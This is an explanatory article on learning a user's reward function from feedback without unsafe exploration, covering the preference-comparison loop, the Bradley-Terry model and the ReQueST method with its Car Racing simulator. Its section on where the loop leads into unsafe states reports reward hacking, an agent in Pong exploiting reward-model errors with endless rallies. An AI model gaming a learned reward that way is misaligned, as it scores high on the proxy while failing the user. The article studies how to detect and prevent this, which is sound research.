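# Learning a user's reward function safely from interactive feedback, with tests on car racing

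## The problem: finding out what a user wants without doing harm on the way

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The reward is normally a formula that somebody has written. This formula is easy to write for chess or Go, where winning is clearly defined, but harder for everyday tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, for which an agent trained on a simple formula will often score well without satisfying its owner. Christiano and colleagues instead had people judge the agent's behaviour, fitted a model to the judgements, and trained the agent on that model.

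Suppose a car must learn to stay on the road with no written reward and no reliable simulator to practise in. Its owner can tell good driving from bad, but has to see some bad driving to judge it. If the car learns from its own experience, it has to actually drive badly. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, describe a car that has to hit a post before it can learn to avoid them. This is the problem of safe exploration, which means learning what is unsafe with few or no real visits to unsafe states.

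A state $s$ is the situation at one moment. In Car Racing, a video game that several of these studies use, it is a small colour image of the car and track from above. An action $a$ is one setting of steering, gas and brake. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T)$. The reward function $R(s, a, s')$ gives a number to each step from one state to the next, and the sum of these numbers over a trajectory is its return. Only the user knows $R$, and only in the sense that they can judge a step when they see it. The reward model $\hat{R}$, usually a neural network, is fitted to the user's answers to predict $R$. An unsafe state is one the user wants the agent to enter rarely or never, such as driving on the grass. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the agent starts without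 knowing the reward function, the unsafe states, or how the environment responds to its actions. The agent can ask the user, but each query (one request for a judgement) takes the user time and effort.

### Why not copy the driver?

The owner could also drive and let the car copy. This is behaviour cloning, in which a program fits a function from states to the driver's actions without needing a reward. But a mistake can take the car into states the recordings don't cover. Because the owner kept to the middle of the road, there may be no example of what to do with two wheels on the kerb. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic bound: a copy that errs with probability $\epsilon$ on the states the expert visited can make up to $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps. With a 1% error rate and 50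 steps, that allows 25 mistakes, compared with half a mistake if errors did not compound. This is a worst case, though mistakes do grow quadratically in some problems.

Later work found an even worse worst case for steering. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz and colleagues (2025) showed that when actions vary continuously, copying errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the system being steered is stable. They also found that expert recordings with good coverage avoid this growth. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) takes the first result to mean that changing the learning procedure alone will not cure the problem. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, cites tasks that agents learned from human demonstrations when the competing reinforcement-learning methods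 failed. Copying is therefore still a serious option when the demonstrations have good coverage.

The main argument for learning a reward model instead of copying the user is that it should still work when conditions change. Reddy and colleagues describe it as a compact representation of what the user wants, which should carry over to new start positions or to a car that handles differently. For example, grass is bad wherever the car starts, but when to turn left depends on the start position. This argument seems right, and it motivates their method, ReQueST, which asks users about imagined behaviour, but they did not test it against a copying agent. A reward model also helps because a copy is limited by the quality of its demonstrator, and because people can often recognise behaviour that they could not demonstrate, such as a backflip by a one-legged robot.

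Ross and colleagues proposed their own remedy, DAgger, and tested it on a kart-racing game among other tasks. The half-trained copy drives, the expert supplies the right action for each state it gets into, and the copy retrains on all the data so far. Under suitable conditions, the mistakes then grow only in proportion to the length of the task. The drawback is that the copy actually gets into those states while it is learning, and learning from a user's judgements has the same difficulty.

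### The standard loop

The method of Christiano and colleagues is now nine years old, and its outline is still the usual starting point. Three processes run side by side:

1. The agent acts in the environment, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts its policy (the rule by which it picks actions) to collect more predicted reward.
2. The program cuts pairs of trajectory segments, one to two seconds long, from what the agent has done and shows them to a person, who picks the better one, calls them equal or declines to compare.
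3. The program refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far, and the agent carries on with the new version.

The first clips come from an untrained policy that acts at random. After that, the program favours pairs of clips on which an ensemble of reward models, all fitted to the same pool of answers, disagrees. In the 2017 experiments, contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, and training on 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward in a set of simulated robot tasks. People judged less than 1% of what the agents did.

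To get from choices to numbers, the loop uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula of 1952 for turning pairwise choices into scores. Write $\hat{R}(\sigma)$ for the predicted return of segment $\sigma$, the sum of the reward model's outputs over its steps. The predicted probability that the person prefers the first segment is

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{\hat{R}(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat{R}(\sigma^1)} + e^{\hat{R}(\sigma^2)}}$$

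If the predicted returns are 3 and 2, the formula gives a probability of $20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4)$, or 73%, that the person picks the first clip. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made more probable. The penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the predicted probability of the person's choice. Here it is 0.31 if the person picked the first clip and 1.31 if they picked the second. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which lowers the 73% to about 71%.

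The formula depends only on the gap between the two returns, so returns of 103 and 102 also give 73%. Comparisons can therefore rank clips, but they do not set a level below which a clip is unacceptable. A choice between two clips of a car in the grass is recorded in the same form as a choice between two clips of decent driving. Kazantzidis and colleagues still use this formula in 2026, and much of their work goes into adding safety to it.

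### Where the loop leads into unsafe states

Every clip in this loop records something the agent did. That was harmless in 2017 because the experiments ran in Atari games and a physics simulator. With a real car, the agent would have to drive off the road to produce a clip of the car leaving it.

Asking all the questions early, while the car is still driving slowly around a car park, does not solve this problem. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training, the agent later reached situations the comparisons did not cover and exploited the reward model's errors there. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless identical rallies. This is reward hacking, behaviour that scores high on the reward model and low on what the user wants. To prevent it, the user has to keep giving feedback as the agent's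 behaviour changes, but in the standard loop the agent carries out new behaviour before the user can judge it.

An agent that happens to avoid danger during training can still fail when it meets that danger later. Reddy and colleagues ran a variant of the loop on a small navigation task with a trap far from the start. The agent rarely came near the trap, so the user never labelled it as unsafe. When the researchers moved the start close to the trap, the agent kept getting caught.

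Two measurements indicate roughly how many accidents plain trial and error causes. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained a standard agent to collect apples on a platform with open edges. Even in the best case, it fell off more than 900 times before it learned not to. On Car Racing, Kazantzidis and colleagues counted roughly 50,000 steps on the grass for a strong standard algorithm, the equivalent of 50 full episodes spent entirely off the road. Both agents had the true reward function from the start, so none of these accidents came from misunderstanding the user.

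### Planning instead of practising

Much of that exposure comes from training the policy. An agent that can plan does not need to practise in the real environment, and several of the later methods therefore use model-predictive control, an older technique from control engineering. It takes the reward model plus a learned simulator, which is a model trained on recorded behaviour to predict what follows from an action. The controller then works in a cycle:

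1. It reads the current state of the real car.
2. It draws up many candidate sequences of actions.
3. It runs each sequence through the learned simulator to get the states the car would pass through.
4. It adds up the predicted rewards along each of these imagined trajectories.
5. It carries out the first action or actions of the best sequence, then starts again from wherever the car has ended up.

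Rahtz and colleagues drew 128 random sequences of 100 steps each, weighted later rewards slightly less than earlier ones, and carried out 50 actions before planning again. Reddy and colleagues looked 50 steps ahead on Car Racing and improved their sequences with gradient steps instead of drawing them at random.

Replanning from the real state keeps the simulator's small errors from accumulating, but the agent can't react to new observations between rounds of planning, and it ignores anything beyond the planning horizon. The plan's safety depends on both the simulator and the reward model. If the simulator fails to predict a skid, or the reward model mistakes grass for road, the car drives off the road with a high predicted score. Planning is also slow, taking about 15 minutes on 50 machines for 15 seconds of play in Rahtz and colleagues' set-up.

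### Four places to count

A learned simulator removes some unsafe visits and moves others to an earlier point, because the recordings have to come from somewhere. To compare methods fairly, one has to count unsafe visits separately at four stages:

1. Collecting data for the simulator. Somebody, or some program, acts in the real environment. Reddy and colleagues used random actions, which can end up anywhere, and argued that one simulator can serve many later tasks, so that the cost spreads out. They also suggested safe expert driving and records of past failures as sources. Kazantzidis and colleagues want some failures in the data, either old ones or staged ones, such as a vehicle rolling gently into foam barriers.
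2. Producing queries. If the clips show real behaviour, the agent has been in every unsafe state that the user sees. If they show hypothetical behaviour, which exists only in the learned simulator, it has not.
3. Training the policy. This is where the 900 falls and the 50,000 steps on grass belong. Training inside the simulator, or planning without a trained policy, brings the number to zero.
4. Deployment. The finished agent acts in the real environment and can still go wrong wherever its models are wrong.

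The standard loop has no simulator to build, and the same real behaviour serves for both queries and training.

Claims of perfectly safe training may not cover the first stage, when data is collected to build the simulator. Kazantzidis and colleagues report zero unsafe states during training for every method that works inside their learned simulator. This is correct for the queries and the training, but to build the simulator for Car Racing they played 600 games in the original environment and sometimes drove unsafely on purpose. They assume the developer already has such recordings, which is fair for a firm with years of driving logs but not for anyone starting without data. Rahtz and colleagues do count this stage, and all the training violations of their ReQueST agent were mistakes by the people who recorded the data.

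### A cost to reduce or a line never to cross

How many unsafe visits are acceptable depends on what safety means for the task. Rahtz and colleagues note that most work treats safety as a soft constraint, which means the agent should keep unsafe visits low. A hard constraint allows none. As examples of hard constraints, they cite one method in which a person blocks dangerous actions during training, and another that starts from a trivial policy known to be safe and widens it step by step.

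A soft constraint subtracts a penalty from the reward for unsafe behavior, so a large enough reward can outweigh it. On Car Racing, Reddy and colleagues set the reward at 10 for reaching a new patch of road and −1 for a step off the road, so the car still gains by driving nine steps across the grass if they lead to one new patch. They chose these values to keep the car from driving too timidly. Raising the penalty makes unsafe behavior less rewarding, but it can also prevent learning. When Rahtz and colleagues raised their standard agent's penalty for a fall from 1 to 5 or 10, it no longer learned the task. Constrained reinforcement learning limits unsafe behavior separately from the reward, but Kazantzidis and colleagues point out that this line of work assumes a known reward function.

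A reward model fitted to a user's answers cannot guarantee a hard limit by itself, because the boundary between safe and unsafe states is then also an estimate. This hardly matters for a car on grass, but it does for a car near a cliff. Kazantzidis and colleagues therefore count the states close to the edge as unsafe, so that an agent can learn about them from controlled visits. Some tasks have no such margin, such as one described by Rahtz and colleagues in which a robot holds a porcelain cup above a stone floor and there is no intermediate state between safe and broken. The best they can suggest is to let the robot drop plastic cups first and hope that the simulator generalises.

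## ReQueST: asking about imagined behaviour

One way to show a user a car leaving the road without driving a real car off it is to make up the clip. Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan, Sergey Levine, Shane Legg and Jan Leike built a method on this idea in 2019 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2020. They called it ReQueST, short for reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation, and describe its queries as "what if?" questions. A program generates a short run of behaviour in a learned simulator, the user labels each step, and a reward model learns from the labels. The agent acts in the real environment only once the user is satisfied with the reward model.

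The method is easiest to follow in the researchers' small navigation test. An agent moves around a square with its lower left corner at (0, 0) and its upper right corner at (1, 1). A goal region lies towards the lower left and a trap towards the upper right. The agent starts at (0, 0) in training, but in the test it starts at (1, 1), close to the trap, and has to get round it to reach the goal. Nobody tells the agent where either region is. Agents trained on their own runs did not find the trap. Leike and Reddy explained in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (2019) that this was because such agents find the goal immediately and then stop exploring.

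### The steps

1. Fit a generative model to recorded trajectories. One part of it produces plausible starting states, and the other, the dynamics model, predicts the next state from the current state and action. The recordings need no rewards or labels, and they can come from any driver, including a program that acts at random.
2. Synthesise queries. The program adjusts an imagined trajectory until it scores high on an acquisition function, which is a measure of how useful it would be to ask about that trajectory. ReQueST has four such functions, so the user sees four kinds of behaviour.
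3. Ask the user to label every step of each trajectory as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. Retrain an ensemble of reward models on all the labels so far.
5. Go back to step 2 with the new ensemble, and stop when the user is satisfied.
6. Deploy a planner that uses model-predictive control with the finished reward model and the dynamics model.

The generative model also gives every trajectory a likelihood, which the program needs in step 2:

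$$p(\tau) = p(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

A trajectory is likely if it begins where recordings tend to begin and if each state follows plausibly from the last state and action. The likelihood has no term for how probable the actions themselves are. A trajectory in which the driver steers straight for a ditch can therefore still be likely, even though no driver in the recordings did this, as long as the resulting states are plausible. If the likelihood did include such a term, a simulator built from careful driving would rate every dangerous manoeuvre as improbable.

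The search in step 2 uses gradients. It starts from a trajectory, calculates how slightly altering each part would change the score, adjusts the whole trajectory a little in the direction that raises the score, and repeats. This is possible because the simulator and the reward models are neural networks, which are smooth functions. The search can get stuck on a trajectory that no small change improves, even when a much better one exists.

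Researchers have long studied active learning, in which programs choose their own training examples. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, gives a toy example in which a classifier trained on 30 randomly chosen labelled examples reaches 70% accuracy, while one that requests labels for 30 examples near its decision boundary reaches 90%. Settles distinguishes programs that ask about existing examples from programs that generate new ones to ask about. The standard preference loop and ReQueST can both use disagreement within an ensemble to decide what to ask, but the standard loop chooses among existing clips and ReQueST generates new ones. In the navigation test, no rule for choosing among existing clips will pick out the trap if none of them shows it.

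### From labels to a predicted reward

Each model in the ensemble is a classifier. For a step $(s, a, s')$ it gives a probability to each of the three labels. ReQueST multiplies each probability by a fixed reward for that label, adds up the results, and averages over the $m$ models:

$$\hat{R}(s,a,s') = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ \sum_{c} p_i(c \mid s,a,s')\, R_c$$

Here $c$ runs over good, unsafe and neutral, and $R_c$ is the reward for that label. In the navigation test, Reddy and colleagues set these rewards at 1 for good, −10 for unsafe and 0 for neutral. Suppose the models on average give a step a 70% chance of being good, 10% of being unsafe and 20% of being neutral. Its predicted reward is $0.7 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-10) + 0.2 \times 0 = -0.3$, which is negative even though the step is more likely to reach the goal than the trap. Any step whose chance of being unsafe is more than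 a tenth of its chance of being good has a negative predicted reward, so a planner that maximises this sum will avoid doubtful places without a separate safety rule.

That caution only helps where the models are uncertain, and a network can be confidently wrong about a place it has no labels for. If all its training examples outside the goal were labelled neutral, it may well predict neutral in the middle of the trap too, with a probability close to 1.

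Unlike a choice between two clips, the label "unsafe" marks a step as unacceptable whatever the alternative. But the researchers set the labels' reward values (1, −10 and 0), and the user's answers can't change them. In this form, ReQueST learns which steps are unsafe but not how bad they are compared with failing to arrive. A user who would accept a small risk for a much faster route can't express that. Rahtz and colleagues point out that a developer can replace these labels with another kind of feedback, and can also change the acquisition functions or the way the agent is trained.

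### Why the program cannot work out the best question

Ideally, the program would ask the queries that most improve the final agent. A query's value of information is the expected rise in the agent's true return from having the answer. This value is impractical to compute here. An imagined trajectory of ten steps, with three possible labels per step, has $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ possible sets of answers. For each set, the program would have to retrain the ensemble, find out how an agent with the new reward model would behave, and estimate how good that behaviour is under the unknown true reward function. It would have to repeat all of this for every small adjustment in the gradient search.

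Reddy and colleagues settle for four scores that are easier to compute, each representing a different reason an answer might be useful. Later work has tried to get closer to the ideal. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists Bayesian methods that keep an explicit probability distribution over possible reward functions and use the expected value of information or the expected information gain. According to the survey, most methods still choose each query without considering later ones. ReQueST has the same limitation, because each of its scores rates a trajectory using the current reward models or the labels collected so far, without accounting for which questions the answer would make it possible to ask next.

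### Uncertainty: where the models disagree

The uncertainty score looks for steps on which the ensemble disagrees. Write $\bar{p}(c)$ for the average of the models' probabilities for label $c$. The disagreement on one step is the average distance of the individual models from $\bar{p}$:

$$u(s,a,s') = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ \sum_{c} p_i(c)\,\ln\frac{p_i(c)}{\bar{p}(c)}$$

The inner sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. *A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2022) lists it among the usual ways to measure disagreement in a committee of models, an approach that goes back to 1992.

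Take just two models and two labels, safe and unsafe. One model gives a step 0.9 for safe and 0.1 for unsafe, and the other gives 0.1 and 0.9. Their average is 0.5 and 0.5. For the model that says 0.9 for safe, the divergence is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368$$

By symmetry the other model gives the same number, so the step scores about 0.37 nats. The maximum for two models is $\ln 2$, about 0.69, reached when each is certain of a different outcome. If both models predict 0.5 and 0.5, each prediction equals the average and the score is 0. Mild disagreement scores very low. For example, predictions of 0.6 and 0.4 from one model and 0.4 and 0.6 from the other give only 0.02.

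*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) explains the reasoning behind an algebraically equivalent score. The best example to ask about is one where the models' combined prediction is uncertain but each model's own prediction is confident, because at least one model must then be wrong and the answer will show which. If every model predicts 50-50, the outcome may really be a coin toss and one more label would teach nothing, so two such models score 0. The score is still in use, and *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (2025) describes it as favouring points where uncertainty comes from diverging hypotheses.

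This argument has a gap for ReQueST, though. A user who always labels the trap as unsafe isn't labelling at random, so if all the models predict 50-50 for a place, they just haven't learned the right label. One label would settle the matter, but the score is still 0. The score is also 0 when all the models confidently make the same mistake. Training several networks from different random starting points makes them likely to differ where they have no data, but it can't guarantee this.

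### High reward, low reward and novelty

A second score is the predicted return. The program looks for the trajectory that the reward model rates highest and asks the user whether it is actually good. This is an effective way to find flaws that an agent could exploit, since the planner will also search for high predicted reward after deployment. The user can then see the reward hacking before the agent carries it out. When Leike and Reddy explain the purpose of each type of query, they link only this one to reward hacking.

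The opposite search produces the trajectory with the lowest predicted return. Its main purpose is to add unsafe behaviour to the training data, since such behaviour is rare in most recordings and in the runs of an agent that is doing well. It also exposes harmless states that the reward model wrongly penalises. If the model has marked a harmless corner of the square as a trap, the worst imagined trajectory will go there and the user will label it neutral. Without that correction, the planner would keep avoiding the corner, and the agent's successful runs would not reveal the mistake.

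The novelty criterion doesn't use the predicted reward. It selects trajectories that differ from those the user has already labelled, so it covers places where all the models make the same prediction without good reason. But it also selects many new places that don't matter.

In theory, the four scores make up for each other's weaknesses, as the trap shows. Suppose the ensemble initially predicts neutral everywhere outside the goal. The trap's predicted reward is then about 0, so neither reward search will target it. The program must first reach it through novelty or disagreement between the models. Once the user has labelled a few steps there as unsafe, the low-reward search produces more trajectories into the same area. The uncertainty search then concentrates on the border, where some models predict unsafe and others neutral, and where the planner most needs accuracy. In practice, Leike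 and Reddy report that how useful each type was depended on the task and on how much data the program had already collected, so there is no fixed ranking. Rahtz and colleagues later kept only the high-reward and low-reward searches.

### Realistic questions or informative ones

An unconstrained search for the highest score readily produces nonsense. Settles describes a 1992 experiment in which Baum and Lang asked people to label handwritten characters generated by a learning program. Many of the images contained no recognisable symbol, only hybrids of several characters, so people had no correct answer to give. A simulator that predicts images can fail in the same way, for example by showing a car dissolving into the track.

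ReQueST guards against this by adding the likelihood of the trajectory to its score. The query is the trajectory that maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where $J$ is one of the four acquisition functions and $\lambda$ is a number, zero or larger, that the developer chooses. Suppose that trajectory A has a score of 0.30 and a log-likelihood of −20, and that the stranger trajectory B has 0.37 and −50. With $\lambda = 0$, only the scores count and the program asks about B. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the totals are 0.28 and 0.32, so B still wins. With $\lambda = 0.01$, they are 0.10 and −0.13, and the program asks about A. The changeover comes at about 0.0023. Since the log-likelihood adds up over the steps, a longer trajectory pays a larger total penalty, and a value of $\lambda$ that suits clips of ten steps may be too strict for clips of fifty.

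The effect on the questions is clearest for novelty queries. On their project page for the Car Racing version, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues describe an imagined car that stays still when they tune the method for realism and heads for the edge of the map and the white void beyond when they tune it for information. Neither behaviour is much use for learning to drive. The other three types of query stayed roughly the same in character but became more extreme. The best setting of $\lambda$ differed between tasks, so the developer has to try several. This is awkward if a real person has to answer the trial questions.

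### What happened in the navigation test

Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with methods adapted from earlier work, which show the user real behaviour from the training environment. In one of them the agent acts at random, and in another it tries to maximise reward under the current reward model. In both, the agent starts at (0, 0) in training and at (1, 1) in the test.

ReQueST's reward model learned to recognise all of the unsafe states without the agent visiting any of them, while the baselines had a failure rate of 75%. Charts in Leike and Reddy's account show that as the number of queries grew, the share of test runs in which ReQueST's agent crashed into the trap fell from about 90% to nearly 0%, while the baselines stayed between 70% and 90%. ReQueST's agent reached the goal in roughly 60 to 80% of runs, and the baselines never reached it.

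Together, these figures mean that ReQueST's agent neither crashed nor reached the goal in roughly a fifth to two fifths of its test runs. Leike and Reddy do not say what it did instead. The class rewards may explain this. The trap gives −10 and staying in neutral territory gives 0, so an agent that is unsure of the way past the trap has little reason to try. If the trap stands for a cliff, this is a better way to fail than crashing, but it is still a failure that the 0% crash rate alone does not show.

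Maps of the predicted reward show where the difference came from. ReQueST's map shows the trap as a region of strong negative reward in the upper right, with borders close to the true ones. The baseline's map doesn't show the trap, and its goal region is wrong. An agent that starts in the lower left corner reaches the goal by moving up and to the right, and from this the baseline's reward model learned to predict reward for continuing in that direction past the goal. This mistake did not show up in the training runs. If the agent started somewhere else and relied on this model, it would stay somewhere beyond the goal, where the model predicts reward but there is none.

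ReQueST made the same kind of error early on but corrected it before deployment. Its high-reward search produced trajectories that continued beyond the goal, the user labelled them neutral, and the next round of training removed the false reward. However, this process corrects only the exploits that the search finds. A planner that starts from a state the queries never covered could find another exploit without the user having had any warning.

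The user also decides when to stop the loop, and the method provides no numerical measure of whether the reward model is good enough. A sensible check is to look at the latest high-reward and low-reward clips. If the high-reward behaviour looks good and the low-reward behaviour looks bad, the obvious faults have gone. However, a trap that no query has covered would not appear in either set of clips.

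Reddy and colleagues also tested the choice of questions on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, where the agent only has to name the digit in an image. The reward model again learned more from labels on synthesised examples than from labels on examples from the training environment.

### How much the navigation test supports

The test leaves out some of the hardest parts of the method. Reddy and colleagues wrote the navigation task's rules of movement into the program instead of learning them from recordings, so every imagined trajectory showed the effects of actions exactly. They also set $\lambda$ to 0, which removes the likelihood from the query objective. An imagined trajectory could then begin beside the trap without penalty, even though training runs never began there. This makes sense in a bare square with known rules, where every position is possible. But the test therefore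 evaluates only the acquisition functions and the reward model, not whether a learned simulator is accurate enough to support them.

According to the code release, *ReQueST*, the user was also a program, a synthetic oracle that supplied the labels in all of the experiments. The oracle has access to the true regions, so it can label a strange query or a blurred image as easily as an ordinary one. The problem that $\lambda$ is meant to prevent, a query that a person can't make sense of, therefore could not arise. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats ease of answering as a separate criterion for selecting queries. It also counts the time it takes to generate a query, because a person may be waiting for it. Kazantzidis and colleagues mainly criticize ReQueST for this delay, since its repeated gradient searches take a lot of computation and the user has to stay available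 while they run.

ReQueST's large advantage in the main result depends on changing the agent's starting position between training and test. Reddy and colleagues describe this test as a sanity check, designed to favour questions about states outside the training distribution. When they kept the starting position the same, ReQueST did no better than the baselines. If the agent will only do what it did in training, clips of real behaviour already cover what it needs to learn, and imagined behaviour doesn't improve its performance.

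This only partly undermines the method. Real cars do set off from new places, so testing from a changed start is fair. The baselines could have avoided their failure by starting some training runs near the trap, but in a real environment this means letting a half-trained agent drive beside a cliff, which is what the user wanted to avoid. A tie is also a good result for a method that queries the user without acting in the real environment, if the baselines had to crash to do equally well. In this test, however, the baselines rarely went near the trap, so the version with an unchanged start does not show how many unsafe visits ReQueST prevents. Measuring that would require a trap on the ordinary route from start to goal.

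The navigation test establishes something narrower than the headline claim but still useful. Given a correct simulator and correct labels, the four searches found a danger that the agent had no reason to approach, and the reward model learned the danger's borders well enough for a planner to keep out. This could have failed if the search over imagined trajectories had used all its questions on empty parts of the square, or if every model in the ensemble had predicted from the start that the trap was harmless.

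### Unsafe visits before the first question

Recording data for ReQueST's simulator may involve visiting unsafe states, which would contradict the claim that ReQueST learns about such states without visiting them. The navigation test can't be used to address this objection, because its rules of movement were written in advance and the simulator needed no recorded data.

Reddy and colleagues reply that the random recordings can be reused for later tasks. How much this helps depends on the number of tasks and on how many trips onto the grass each method needs. Suppose the random recordings involve 300 trips, and a method that learns from real clips needs 60 for every new task. The two methods are level after five tasks, and ReQueST is ahead from the sixth. For a single task, ReQueST needs five times as many trips. The calculation also assumes that the simulator stays valid. If the owner fits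 new tyres or takes the car to an icy country, part of the data is out of date, and replacing it means more trips onto the grass.

Averaging unsafe visits over many tasks is reasonable when the constraint is soft, such as a foam barrier that the car scrapes 300 times. It doesn't work for a hard constraint such as a cliff, where even one visit is intolerable, because the first random excursion destroys the car and leaves no later tasks to average over.

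The researchers' other suggestion, recording safe driving by an expert, removes the unsafe visits to the extent that the expert is careful. But the simulator then has no data on what happens off the road, which is exactly what the program will use it to predict. When Rahtz and colleagues removed the unsafe recordings from their data and retrained everything, safety after deployment did not change significantly. This is encouraging, though the result comes from one family of simple environments.

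The likelihood term gives limited protection here because it comes from the same model that makes the predictions, so it can be high for a confident mistake. A simulator trained only on asphalt may assign a high probability to the car rolling over a wet verge as it would along the road. This does limited damage to the reward model, because the user labels what the picture shows. If there is grass under the wheels, the user labels it "unsafe", which is correct even though the real car would have moved differently. The same mistake can still send the real car into a skid, because the planner relies on the predicted motion.

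## ReQueST on Car Racing

In the navigation test, Reddy and colleagues wrote the rules of movement into the program, so ReQueST didn't have to learn a simulator. In Car Racing, each state is a picture, so ReQueST has to learn from recordings how to predict the next picture after a turn of the wheel.

The player sees a car and a stretch of track from above, and controls the steering (from −1 for full left to 1 for full right), the gas and the brake (each from 0 to 1). The car starts at rest in the middle of the road. Every episode has a new random track, so memorising a circuit doesn't help. According to the official documentation, Gymnasium's *Car Racing*, this is "the easiest control task to learn from pixels", although it runs rather fast for human players and the car's powerful rear-wheel drive makes it unwise to accelerate in a bend. The standard image is 96 × 96 pixels, but Reddy and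 colleagues used 64 × 64. They ended each episode after at most 1,000 steps. When Kazantzidis and colleagues drove episodes of that length from the keyboard, each took about 30 seconds, so 50 steps last roughly a second and a half.

### Two ways of keeping score

In the standard game, the car earns $1000/N$ points the first time it visits each of the track's $N$ patches and loses 0.1 points every step. If it drives far off the track, it loses 100 points and the episode ends. Driving on the grass next to the road has no separate penalty. The game is usually considered solved when an agent averages 900 points over 100 consecutive trials, which, according to *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), leaves room for very few mistakes.

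Reddy and colleagues replaced this scheme with ReQueST's three labels. A step onto a new patch of road earns 10, a step off the road earns −1, and a step on road the car has already covered earns 0. The two schemes give very different numbers for the same drive. The table is for a track of 280 patches and a drive of 1,000 steps.

| Drive | Standard score | Score in the ReQueST test |
|---|---|---|
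| Every patch, never off the road | 900 | 2,800 |
| Every patch, 200 steps off the road | 900 | 2,600 |
| Half the patches, never off the road | 400 | 1,400 |
| Standing still | −100 | 0 |

No drive can reach 1,000 under the standard scheme, so a score of 1,700 is only possible under the other one. Kazantzidis and colleagues used the same rewards of 10 and −1, and the algorithm they trained on the true reward averaged around 2,800, which they describe as the highest possible score. The assumed 280 patches are therefore realistic.

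The new scheme counts driving on grass, which the standard score ignores, but gives it little weight. This affects nearly every conclusion we can draw from the test about safety.

### A simulator in three parts

The simulator uses a design that Ha and Schmidhuber published in 2018. It has three parts, and the program trains the encoder before the other two.

1. The encoder compresses each image into 32 numbers, and a matching decoder turns 32 numbers back into an image. A 64 × 64 colour image consists of 12,288 numbers, so most of the detail has to go. Training reduces the difference between the original image and the reconstruction, which pushes the encoder to keep whatever matters most for redrawing the scene.
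2. A recurrent network with 256 units serves as memory. At every step it takes in the 32 numbers, the action and its own previous contents, and updates those contents. It is there because one picture doesn't contain the whole state of the game. For example, a picture of the road does not clearly show which patches the car has already visited.
3. A mixture density network uses the memory to predict the next 32 numbers. Instead of a single prediction it gives five, each with a spread and a weight.

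If $z_t$ stands for the 32 numbers at step $t$, $a_t$ for the action and $h_t$ for the memory, the prediction has the form

$$p(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t, h_t) = \sum_{k=1}^{5} w_k\, \mathcal{N}(z_{t+1};\, \mu_k, \sigma_k)$$

where each $\mathcal{N}$ is a bell curve with centre $\mu_k$ and spread $\sigma_k$, and the five weights $w_k$ add up to 1. Several predictions are useful because the next picture is often uncertain. The road beyond the edge of the image may bend left or right. A network that had to settle on one answer would tend to predict something in between, such as a straight road, which may be wrong in both cases.

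In *World Models* (2018), the encoder and decoder together have about 4.3 million adjustable parameters, and the other two parts have about 420,000. So most of the simulator's parameters model what the game looks like, and about a tenth as many model how it moves. That paper's training data came from 10,000 episodes of random driving.

The reward model is an ensemble of four networks. Its input is the 32 numbers and the 256 memory values, 288 in all. Before the first query, Reddy and colleagues trained it on a small set of labelled demonstrations by a slow, cautious driver in the real game. The finished agent drove faster than this driver and reached more new patches, so it did more than reproduce the demonstrations.

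Each query in this test is a 50-step clip, and the planner also looks 50 steps ahead. Each round produces one clip for each of the four acquisition functions, and the user labels every step, so a round takes about 200 labels. A person would find this tedious, but a simulated user can provide the labels without human effort.

### Queries that made no sense

When ReQueST searches for a query, it normally adjusts the whole trajectory. For a 50-step clip on Car Racing, that means adjusting the 32 numbers that encode each frame and the three controls at each step, nearly 1,800 values in total. Only the likelihood term discourages implausible jumps between frames, so the search could move the road out from under the car if that raised the acquisition score enough.

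Raising $\lambda$, the weight of that term, should fix this, but Reddy and colleagues found that the clips stayed incomprehensible even at high values. They do not explain why in detail. The search itself was probably part of the problem, since they report that the version they switched to was easier to optimise.

They made two fixes. One was to start every clip from a real state in the recordings instead of an invented one, so the search no longer has to find a believable picture of a car on a track.

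The other repair ties each later frame to the simulator's predictions. The loose form lets the search reweight the simulator's five predictions, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for departing from the original weights. Suppose the simulator gives a weight of 0.9 to the car holding the road and 0.1 to a skid. A search for unsafe behaviour can put all the weight on the skid. It then picks the chance outcomes as well as the driving, though it still can't produce an outcome unrelated to the five predictions.

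In the strict form, the search chooses only the actions, and the simulator computes each next state as the weighted average of its predictions. Reddy and colleagues write this as $\lambda = \infty$, because no gain in the acquisition score can outweigh a departure from the simulator. Control engineers call this a shooting method. They call the original approach, which also adjusts the states, collocation. With a fixed starting state, a 50-step clip has only 150 adjustable values, three controls per step.

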